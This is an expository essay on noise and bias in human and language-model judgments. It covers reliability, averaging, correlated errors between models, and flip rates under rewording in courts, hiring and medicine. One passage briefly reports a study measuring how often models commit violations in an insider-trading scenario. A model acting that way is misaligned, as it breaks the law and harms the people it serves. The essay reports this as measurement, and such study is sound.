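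| Judges | Tasks | Accuracy | G | Rs | C | Gain from a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Replacing experts with formulas fitted to their own judgments barely improved accuracy, largely because of the experts' higher C. The experts seem to have known or noticed things that the researchers' lists of cues left out. Their weights look worse than the novices', but their tasks were also less predictable. After allowing for this and for C, Karelaia and Hogarth found no difference in weighting, though the experts applied their weights more consistently.

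People weighted cues less well when there were more than three. G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more, while Rs did not change. Telling people whether each prediction had been right did not measurably improve their learning, but telling them how the cues relate to the outcome did.

These averages come mostly from laboratory tasks, often with two or three artificial cues and no hidden information for a judge to use, which favors the formula. Kaufmann and Wittmann used only realistic tasks and excluded studies that gave the judges feedback. The formula beat the judges in 42 of their 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, though the uncertainty range for experts includes zero. For weather forecasters predicting temperature and rain, the gain was zero in all four tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth cite these forecasters as extremely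 accurate experts, so the forecasters' judgments may have had little inconsistency to remove.

### Bias and noise

The lens model equation uses correlations, so it doesn't measure whether a judge's ratings are too high or too low overall. If the hiring manager rated everyone 20 points too high, r would be the same. Dawes defends this by arguing that most such decisions involve choosing the best few from a group, so only the ranking matters. But that defense doesn't apply to a court that detains everyone above a 40% risk. A judge whose estimates are always 20 points too high would also detain people whose risk is between 20% and 40%.

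The error equation does include severity. As Daniel Kahneman explains in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose two probation officers estimate the risk of rearrest for two male defendants, once in March and again in October. The true risks are 55% for the 24-year-old and 31% for the 44-year-old.

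| | Man of 24 (55%) | Man of 44 (31%) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A, March and October | 73%, 67% | 35%, 41% |
| Officer B, March and October | 47%, 53% | 37%, 31% |

The eight estimates are on average 5 points too high, so the bias is 5. Officer A's average is 54% and Officer B's is 42%, each 6 points from the overall average of 48%, so the level noise is 6. Officer A also sees a bigger difference between the two men than Officer B does, 32 points compared with 16. This leaves each officer's view of each man 4 points from what the officer's general severity would suggest, so the pattern noise is 4. Finally, every estimate is 3 points above or below the same officer's average for the same man, which makes the occasion noise 3. The squares add up:

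5² + 6² + 4² + 3² = 25 + 36 + 16 + 9 = 86

This is also the average of the eight squared errors. If the officers had no bias, the figure would fall only to 61, so most of the error here is noise. Kahneman suspects that this is common.

Now suppose the court gives every case to one officer. This removes the level noise, but the officer's severity becomes part of the bias. With Officer A alone, the bias is 11 points and the mean squared error rises to 146. With Officer B alone, the bias is 1 point in the other direction and the error falls to 26. Replacing many judges with one always makes decisions more uniform, but it can make them more or less accurate, depending on the judge.

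Noise is easier to measure than bias because an audit like the insurance company's can measure it without the outcomes that measuring bias requires. Even a perfect judge has some error, because an outcome is a yes or a no, not a percentage. The officer described earlier, who alternated between 80% and 30% for men whose true risk was 55%, had no bias and 25 points of noise. That noise added 0.25 squared, or 0.0625, to her score, raising it from 0.25 to 0.31.

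### How unsteadiness limits accuracy, and why averaging helps

Reliability is the correlation between a judge's predictions for the same cases on two occasions. Think of each prediction as a steady part, which the judge would repeat, plus a random part, which is different every time. Reliability is then the steady part's share of the total variance. The random part has no connection with the outcome, so it can only dilute the judge's accuracy:

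accuracy = accuracy of the steady part × √reliability

Even if the steady part were perfect, accuracy could not exceed the square root of the reliability. The pathologists' two readings of the same biopsies correlated at 0.61, so their readings could not have correlated above 0.78 with any outcome, however well they understood the disease. The same limit applies to Rs, because no weighted sum can predict random variation.

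Averaging shrinks the random part. If the total variance is 1 and the reliability is ρ, the average of n independent judgments has a steady variance of ρ and a random variance of (1 − ρ)/n. Working out the steady share gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a reliability of 0.70, five judgments give 3.5/3.8, or 0.92. The limit on accuracy goes up from 0.84 to 0.96.

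The next table applies this to the hiring manager, who applies good weights inconsistently, and to her colleague, who applies poor weights consistently. Their reliabilities are 0.49 and 0.90, on the assumption that all their departures from their own weights are random.

| Judgments averaged | Manager's accuracy | Colleague's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
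| 10 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Formula fitted to the judge | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The manager gains most from her second opinion and less from each later one, while the colleague gains almost nothing because he makes the same mistakes every time.

The averaged judgments also have to be independent. A manager who remembers what she wrote last week will repeat last week's error, so the average will improve less than the formula predicts.

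Averaging several people's judgments can improve accuracy more than averaging one person's repeated judgments, because it also cancels weights that only one of them uses. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings, the correlation with the diagnoses was 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical formula fitted to one psychologist's ratings. Fitting a formula to the averaged ratings lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33, since little randomness was left to remove and the formula lost some knowledge that the psychologists shared. However, averaging required all 29 psychologists to rate every patient, while a fitted formula can be applied to new patients without further ratings.

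### What to expect from a language model

A language model that gives the same answer to the same file every time has no occasion noise, so there is no point in running it again. Any errors must come from the weight it gives each fact, its general severity or the way it combines facts. Such a model could easily be consistent but weight the facts poorly. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) found a case like this in consumer credit, where the cues predicted five models' decisions very well (AUC of 0.91 to 0.94) but the decisions were right only 44% to 54% of the time.

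If an employer replaces ten managers with one such model, the differences between the managers disappear, and applicants lose the chance of meeting a more lenient one. Any mistake in the model's weights then affects every applicant in the same way. Making the model more consistent would not help, but better weights would, such as weights fitted to outcomes.

A formula fitted to a steady model's answers may or may not improve on them. A steady model can still have an Rs well below 1, like the manager who insisted on both tests, and the formula would then remove a fixed rule instead of random variation. This helps if the rule is bad, but hurts if the model was using relevant information in the text that the list of cues leaves out.

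A model whose answers vary from run to run may be inaccurate on a single run even if its weights are good. If it has the manager's figures, averaging five runs should raise its accuracy from 0.38 to 0.49. But if G is 0.5 and Rs is 0.7, averaging five runs only raises it from 0.21 to 0.27, and no number of runs would get it past 0.30. So whether the extra runs are worth paying for depends on G, which nobody can measure without outcomes.

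Setting the temperature to 0 is no substitute for averaging, because it hides the close calls that an average of many runs would show. When a model answers without writing out any reasoning, its token probabilities already give the share of "yes" answers that an unlimited number of runs would produce. Averaging repeated runs of the same prompt doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording, because every run shares it.

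Running every case twice and fitting a weighted sum to the answers shows whether a model is inconsistent or follows a stable rule. If the two runs correlate at 0.98, random variation alone would allow the correlation between the answers and the weighted sum (Rs) to be as high as 0.99. An Rs of 0.80 would then mean that the model is following a stable rule that the weighted sum does not capture. Testing whether that rule is good requires comparing the answers with actual outcomes.

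## How far one model agrees with itself and with other models

Researchers have run the same cases more than once through dozens of models. Recent models usually repeat their own answers. Different models disagree more often than one model disagrees with itself, but they also make many of the same mistakes, so a second model may not catch the first one's errors.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

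Even at temperature 0, a model's answers can change with the number of requests a server is handling, because that affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers. For example, if a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model keeps more digits than this, but it carries out billions of additions, so rounding differences can still change its answer.

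Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 runs gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on other users' requests, all 1,000 runs produced the same text. The change slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42.

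Different generations of chips also add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so two hospitals that run the same model at temperature 0 on different chips can get different answers. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, wrote code that makes the main calculations identical on three generations of NVIDIA chips. They also found that the software for one Llama model inserts the current date into every prompt. Tests that ran over two days therefore used slightly different prompts, and up to 37.6% of the outputs differed as a result.

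Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are the most exposed to numerical nondeterminism, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Users often cannot set the temperature of these models to 0. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for such models, while DeepSeek's accepts it and ignores it. A hospital that set DeepSeek's reasoning model to 0 would see no error message and might wrongly conclude that the answers would no longer vary.

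Lowering the temperature doesn't always make a model more consistent, even where the setting works. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) ran seven models through an insider-trading scenario in six batches of 300 trials. A model's rate of violations varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between batches, about as much as the share of heads would vary between batches of 300 coin tosses. Lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation.

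### Running the same case again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested three leading models of early 2025 on 500 hard cases, all decided by US federal appeals courts with one judge dissenting. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into five paragraphs, with the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that the models would not recognize the case. Each model then judged each case 20 times at temperature 0, reasoning step by step before naming the party that should win.

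| Model | Questions on which the winner changed at least once | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The o1 model, which always runs at temperature 1, changed the winner it picked on 14 of 50 questions. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight given to each argument, as the opinions of two human judges might.

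These percentages make the models look more erratic than they are, because a single contrary answer in 20 runs counts as inconsistency. If a model favors the same party 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 runs goes the other way is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), even though any two runs disagree less than 10% of the time. On many of the questions where GPT-4o and Gemini changed their answers, nearly all of the model's runs agreed. The cases were also chosen to be difficult, since professional judges had split over them.

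Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, compared how much the prices set by models and by people varied in an auction experiment. Forty people had each sold items for 60 rounds, setting a minimum price between 0 and 100 in each round. The researchers had three models play 40 sellers each, and gave every seller an age, a gender and a field of study based on real people. The standard deviation of the prices was 23 for people, 12 for GPT-4o and 8 for each of two Claude models. Prices in a repeat of the experiment correlated above 0.99 with those in the first run, and changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made little difference.

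The figure of 23 combines the differences between 40 people with each person's changes from round to round, so the study doesn't show how often a person or a model would repeat a judgment of the same case. It does show that one model playing 40 people has much less variety than 40 people. The variety reduced the human sellers' earnings only slightly in this game, to 32.8 per round compared with 33.0 to 34.5 for the models.

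Newer models are mostly more consistent. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports repeat tests of several models on nine sets of questions. Through the API, which other software uses to send prompts, GPT-5.3 Instant repeated its answers at least 95% of the time on seven of the nine sets. The rate fell to 90% on everyday moral disputes and 85% on difficult factual questions. Answers in the ordinary chat window were often less consistent. In one test of common sense, GPT-5.4 Thinking repeated its answer on 96% of the items through the API, but only 78% in the chat window. Researchers usually test through the API, so a recruiter who pastes CVs into a chat window may get less consistent answers than published tests suggest.

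Some companies also sell decision models, which return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes an October 2026 test in which five of these models each compared 50 pairs of texts twice. Four made the same choice both times on every pair, and the fifth did so on 96% of pairs. Their probabilities changed by 0.007 to 0.039 on average between the two runs, and by at most 0.111. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that Jev, a decision model, changed about 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers at least once in five passes, and only when its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. In the same study, Luna, an ordinary language model, graded 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71 of them (87%).

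These movements in probability give a rough idea of how often decisions about people might change between runs. Suppose a court detains everyone whose estimated risk is 40% or higher. A decision flips when two runs give estimates on opposite sides of 40%. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share of decisions that flip equals the average movement between runs, which is at most about 4% for these models. If all the scores lie between 20% and 60%, the share rises to about 10%. So the same model may be much less consistent in a court where most defendants are close to the cutoff than in one with many clear cases.

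The closest test to a prediction about a patient is in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), which gave several models the same clinical triage scenarios 30 times each, along with drone and investment tasks. Most models' answers clustered tightly, but Grok 4's varied noticeably in the triage and drone tasks when the risk was moderate or high.

Language-model agents have more opportunities to vary because they take several steps. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran 50 tasks from a clinical benchmark five times each. The agent had to look up patient records and then, where appropriate, order a test or a drug. With a Llama model at temperature 0.7, the agent placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of them it placed an order on some runs and none on others,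 and in 28 the code, value or dose differed between runs. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark's pass-or-fail score did not show these differences because all five runs failed.

The number of tasks with any difference can only grow as researchers add runs, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also calculated how often two runs of the same task differ. For the Llama model, the rate was 78% at temperature 0.7 and 33% at 0.05. For a smaller Qwen model, the rates were 29% and 8%. Both models are far smaller than the ones hospitals would rent from a large provider, and they failed most of the tasks, so these rates probably don't apply to better models. On the researchers' own machine, temperature 0 gave exactly reproducible results.

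A model may also be less consistent when it reads its own earlier notes. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 26 models, some of which were stable when researchers repeated a single question but changed their decisions once the prompt included a record of their previous reasoning. A hospital changes the prompt in a similar way when it adds the model's assessment to the chart and asks again the next day.

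A model can also score consistently because it doesn't distinguish between cases. In a test described in *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), two Claude models scored each of 89 passages of text five times. Claude Sonnet 5's scores varied less than Claude Opus 5's (a typical spread of 0.27 against 0.71), largely because Sonnet gave almost every passage a zero on one criterion.

### Differences between models

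Grades can vary more between models than between repeated runs of one model. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, uses GPT-4o mini to grade other models' answers between 0 and 1, for example on whether an answer sticks to its source. When GPT-4o mini graded 200 answers per task ten times at temperature 0, the standard deviation of its grades for the same answer ranged from 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the criterion. When GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 graded the same 200 answers, the standard deviation between the three models ranged from 0.100 to 0.221.

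That is two to four times larger. Because the error equation adds squares, the choice of model contributes about 5 to 17 times as much to mean squared error as repetition does.

Part of the disagreement between models is level noise. Mistral-Large-3 gave an average grade of 0.90 for sticking to the source and GPT-4o mini gave 0.82, because GPT-4o mini accepted a causal claim only if the source stated it outright. But the models also ranked the answers differently, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68. This is pattern noise, which adding a fixed number to the strict model's grades would not remove.

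*The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a smaller gap between a model's agreement with itself and its agreement with another model. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, each judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 86% of a model's verdicts matched its own most common verdict for that pair. The two models' most common verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 pairs, or 76%.

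The 86% agreement within a model and the 76% agreement between models are not directly comparable. The 86% is how often a single verdict matched the majority. Two single verdicts agree less often than that, because either can differ from the majority. If every pair had the average flip rate of 14%, two runs of the same model would agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The true figure is somewhat higher, because a few pairs produced most of the flips. The 76% between models is how often two majority verdicts matched. Taking a majority cancels out most of the random variation, so single verdicts from different models would match less often. With only 29 pairs, the agreement between models could also be anywhere from about 58% to 88%.

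Yagubyan also randomized the order of the two answers from run to run, and GPT-4o mini tended to prefer whichever came first, so changes in order may have caused some of the flips. At temperature 0 the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan estimates that at temperature 1 a majority vote needs 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, although for the most contested pairs even 50 runs were not enough.

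Grading text differs from predicting what will happen to a person. Yagubyan also deliberately used answers that were close in quality, which produces more flips than a typical set of patients or defendants would. The relative size of the variation within one model and between models is more likely to carry over, because the differences between models came from their standards, and models may well also differ in what they count as a dangerous defendant.

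*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave a Qwen, a Gemini and a GPT model identical facts about simulated patients, revealed in four stages. At each stage the model could name a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer. All three chose the same action in only 63 of 200 situations, and in 13 of the 50 where all the facts had been revealed. In those 50, Qwen still asked for more information half the time, although there was none left to give, while Gemini named a diagnosis in 92%. The models seem to differ widely in how much evidence they need before naming a diagnosis.

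### Models and human raters of work

*From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, *Personnel Psychology*, 2026) compares language models' ratings of employees' work with individual and pooled human ratings. It covers 744 pieces of written work and five models: GPT-4, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek v3. The standard was the consensus of a separate panel of experts. The best models' ratings correlated with that consensus at up to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the pooled human ratings. The models were also more consistent than the human raters.

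Pooled ratings are usually harder to beat than one manager's. The newer models showed little halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality raise the ratings of others, while GPT-4 showed more of it.

The standard was expert opinion, not a later outcome. If the experts and the models both favored polished prose over sound analysis, that would raise the correlation. Rating a finished report is also easier than predicting who will write good reports next year, because the rater can judge the quality from the text.

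### Shared mistakes

Averaging several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) studied this using more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on many questions because both are right.

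In one dataset of 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have agreed a third of the time by chance. In the other dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

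Some of this agreement would arise even if the models had no flaw in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Still, shared errors make agreement between models a less reliable sign that an answer is right.

Kim and colleagues did a similar analysis for hiring. Twenty models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions (1,800 pairs), and the researchers rated 450 of those pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65.

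This figure is probably too high because the researchers treated the human rating as the truth, so any mistake in it shows up in every model's error. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', two models with unrelated errors would still have measured errors that correlate at 0.5. Comparing the ratings with later job performance would avoid this problem, but it would require data on people who were hired despite low ratings.

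The cost of correlated errors follows from the same calculation as the gain from averaging one judge's repeated judgments. If n judges each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table shows the typical error of the average when each judge's own error is typically 10 percentage points.

| Judges averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.65 | ρ = 1 |
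|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.65, twenty models are barely better than two. The last column describes repeated runs of a model that always gives the same answer. If all of a court's probation officers consult a single model that rates the 24-year-old man 15 points too high, they and the reviewer on appeal all get the same error. A similar model from another company may rate him 12 points too high.

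On the 500 legal questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave the same answer 79% of the time. Given their accuracy, this implies that both were wrong about 36% of the time, compared with 22% if their errors had been unrelated. When they agreed, they matched the court in only 54% of cases, no better than GPT-4o alone. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models learned from similar legal texts, or that the five-paragraph summaries favored one side. The second explanation would apply equally to a court whose models all read the same summary of the case.

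Using one model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a grader accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The overestimate was often largest for models from the grader's own company. A hospital that has one model review another's predictions could therefore underestimate the error rate.

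### When many employers use similar models

Kim and colleagues also used their résumé ratings to simulate a labor market. In the first version, every employer has the same job to fill and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview, about as many as if five or six employers had chosen at random. If all 20 used the same model, they would pick the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would get no interview.

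Some of the people shut out may have been unsuitable for the job, and the first version of the simulation also doesn't account for one person being able to take only one job. The second version therefore has 30 employers who each hire one of 60 applicants, and each applicant ranks the employers in a random order. The applicants who found jobs did better when every employer used the same model. Those the model ranked highest received several offers and could take the one they liked best, and the employers they turned down moved on to the next person on the list.

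Applying widely also helped less when employers shared a model. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model, because the same model scored the résumé each time.

Employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, because the applicants with the best human ratings were then less likely to find a job. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

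This result depends on the fixed number of jobs. When the common model underrates one applicant, someone else gets the job, so the number of people hired stays the same. Courts and hospitals have no fixed total that limits their mistakes in this way. If a model used in every county overrates the risk of young men with short records, judges detain more of them everywhere. Similarly, a patient whose illness the model misses is no better off at another hospital that uses the same model.

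## Changes to a case that should not change the prediction

A model can give the same answer every time it reads a file but a different answer when someone writes up the same facts another way. Suppose two 24-year-old men each have three prior convictions and a felony charge. One clerk records the first man's facts as a list, and another describes the second man in a paragraph that opens with the charge. A model with no random variation might always estimate the first man's risk of rearrest at 45% and the second man's at 37%. A court with a 40% cutoff would then detain the first man and release the second, but an audit that only repeated the prompts would find the model perfectly consistent.

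The logistic regression would give both men 55%, because it never receives the write-up. A language model reads it, so the headings, sentence order and choice of adjectives can all affect its answer. Training may reduce these effects, but it isn't guaranteed to remove them.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of decisions that reverse when an irrelevant detail of the case changes. To measure it, researchers write two versions of each case, get a decision on each, and count the cases where the decisions differ. For example, a model might estimate the risk of rearrest for ten defendants from two versions of each defendant's file.

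| Defendant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts as a list | 85% | 72% | 61% | 55% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 31% | 22% | 12% |
| Facts as a paragraph | 81% | 75% | 52% | 58% | 37% | 47% | 45% | 26% | 25% | 10% |

With a cutoff of 40%, the decision changes for defendants 5 and 7, so the flip rate is 20%. The court would detain six people under either version, so its totals would not reveal these changes. With a cutoff of 60%, the decision changes only for defendant 3, for a flip rate of 10%. If the model answers only "yes" or "no", a new wording can also shift the level of risk at which it switches to "yes".

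Some of these flips may be noise, so a careful study also runs the same version of a case twice and compares the two flip rates.

If detaining a defendant amounts to predicting his rearrest, a flip proves that one of the two predictions is wrong, whether or not he is rearrested. Defendants 5 and 7 both flipped, so at least 2 of the 20 decisions are wrong. In general, the error rate averaged over the two versions is at least half the flip rate. A low flip rate doesn't show that the error rate is low, since a judge who detains everybody never flips.

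### Résumés with the same qualifications

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured flip rates for job applications. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each. Each candidate's résumé came in five forms: bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, polished prose like an AI writing assistant's, and a version with the jumbled layout that can result when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check that the facts were intact rejected 5 of the 510 résumés.

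Each model scored every résumé separately against the job's requirements, and the candidate with the higher score won the comparison. Validity is the share of comparisons between unequal candidates in which the stronger candidate won. The flip rate is the share of comparisons whose result changed when both résumés switched from bullet points to another format.

| Screening method | Validity | Flip rate |
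|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.781 | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.644 | 41.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.576 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | 28.5% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 0.488 | 4.0% |
| Keyword matching (TF-IDF) | 0.476 | 5.2% |

Keyword matching scores a résumé by the words it shares with the job's requirements, giving rare words more weight. It was by far the steadiest method, partly because the rewritten résumés kept many of the matching phrases. Its flip rate of 4% implies an error rate of at least 2%, but its actual error rate in picking the stronger candidate was about 51%, roughly the same as guessing at random.

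The language models' flip rates overstate the harm in one way, because 3 of the 15 possible pairs for each job consisted of equally qualified people, and a change from a tie to a narrow win counted as a flip. The rates also understate the harm, because both résumés in a pair always changed form together. A model that added five points to every polished résumé would show no flips in this test, but real applicants choose their own style, and those five points could decide who gets the interview.

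The format of the instructions also mattered. Llama 3.1's validity was only 0.622 until the researchers put the prompt into the chat format used in its training. These are small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates may well be lower for the models that large employers use.

### How the question is put

In 2024 the US federal judge Kevin Newsom suggested that language models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of words, in a case about whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covers installing an in-ground trampoline. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 138 hypothetical insurance disputes and 15 models, putting each question in nine formats. One asked whether the policyholder is covered, "yes or no", and another ended with "no or yes". Others asked whether the policyholder is not covered, asked the model to agree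 or disagree with a statement, or offered the two answers as options A and B.

The models reached the same conclusion in all nine formats for only 9 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs. GPT-4 was the most consistent, reaching the same conclusion in at least eight formats for 68 of the 138 disputes.

The test is harsh, because one stray answer in nine counts as inconsistency and a question such as whether you disagree that John is not covered would confuse many people. Four of the formats, three of them with negation or disagreement, produced about two-thirds of the stray answers. None of the 15 models was a reasoning model. But without those four formats, models were still unanimous in only about a third of the combinations, even though the remaining formats were innocuous. A lawyer could try several formats and show the court only the one that favored the client, which Purushothama and colleagues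 call "prompt shopping".

Some of the models were steady because they answered almost every dispute the same way. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and one version of Llama 3.1 answered "not covered" every time. In an earlier survey, a majority of people answered "not covered" for only 54 of the same disputes.

### Survival rates and death rates

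Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios for *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* in which somebody must decide whether to accept a risky option, such as a treatment or an investment. One version gave the chance of success, say 60%, and the other gave the same odds as a 40% chance of not succeeding. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at temperature 0.

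The answer changed in 32.4% of the pairs. The rate ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 63% for GPT-4o mini, with GPT-5 at 33%. Most often, an "uncertain" in the success version became a "no" in the failure version, or a "yes" became an "uncertain". Only 0.6% of pairs went from "yes" to "no". The practical effect therefore depends on how a clinic treats uncertain cases. It would act differently in 11% to 13% of the pairs if it goes ahead only on a "yes", and in 20% to 22% if it also goes ahead on an "uncertain".

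Zhang and colleagues also ran 32 of the scenarios three times on three of the models. Two runs with the same wording disagreed 7% of the time, compared with 34% for two runs with different wordings. Testing only with repeated prompts would have missed most of the inconsistency.

The simplest remedy, stating both figures in the prompt, worked best. The answer then changed in 6.7% of the pairs, about the same as between repeated runs. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and judge by those reduced the rate only to 22.8%. The first result isn't surprising, because the two prompts become nearly identical once both contain both figures. Stating both figures puts the information in a single form, as a regression requires. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show which wording led to better advice.

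Such wording affects doctors too. Wang and Redelmeier (*Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, 2024) compared models with doctors on ten well-known biases. They wrote a short clinical case for each bias, in two versions with the same facts, and had GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answer as 500 imaginary clinicians with different specialties and experience. GPT-4 recommended a lung cancer operation 75% of the time when the case gave survival rates and 12% of the time when it gave death rates, according to Petrova (*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, 2025). The difference was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 for doctors in earlier studies of a similar case.

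The order of the facts also mattered. GPT-4 listed a blood clot in the lungs as a possible diagnosis every time the description opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it opened with the patient's history of chronic lung disease.

GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, a calculation that doctors often get wrong, it correctly accounted for how common a disease is when interpreting a screening test. Gemini, by contrast, showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case, and in some other cases it erred in the opposite direction from people. Both models presumably learned from much the same human writing, so if they had simply absorbed human biases from it, they should have erred in the same way.

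The evidence for each bias comes from a single case, though, and simulating 500 clinicians is closer to running one model 500 times than to asking 500 doctors. Both models are also long out of date. Zhang and colleagues found the framing effect in newer models, and their 240 scenarios give a better idea of how common it is.

### Extra details

Real files also contain facts that have little to do with the prediction. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, had four models score the risk of hospitalization for 50 invented psychiatric patients. Each patient's description included 15 facts the researchers considered relevant, such as diagnosis and hours of sleep. They added irrelevant facts five at a time, up to 50, such as eye color, favorite season and whether the patient likes chocolate. They tested four versions of the instructions and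 repeated each prompt five times, for a total of 44,000 runs.

Panda and colleagues measured how far each patient's average score moved, in either direction, from the score based on the 15 facts alone. They conclude that irrelevant facts made the scores less stable in nearly all settings, but their detailed results are more mixed. The movement grew with the number of irrelevant facts in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and instructions, or in 8 under the stricter threshold they used to account for running many tests. It grew under all four versions of the instructions for GPT-4o mini, but under only one for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

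The first five irrelevant facts caused the biggest jump in distance from the starting score, which Panda and colleagues take as a sign that even a little clutter does damage. Some of that jump could be chance. The starting score's distance from itself is zero by definition, but two averages of five runs on the same prompt typically differ by about half the standard deviation of a single run. A second set of runs on the original 15 facts would have given a fairer baseline.

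Some of the added facts, such as relationship status and exercise, may also have a real connection with psychiatric admission. It is harder to defend adding 0.5 points for having a driver's license, as one response did on the grounds that this might be a barrier to getting care.

A single vivid detail can change a prediction more than many dull ones. Nadkarni, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, wrote cases with one most likely diagnosis and then added a detail that suggests a rarer one. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle pain for five days, probably from an ordinary respiratory infection. The added detail is that he returned from Nigeria a week ago, which suggests malaria. The researchers asked 47 clinicians, some of them medical students, and 22 models to pick the most probable of four diagnoses.

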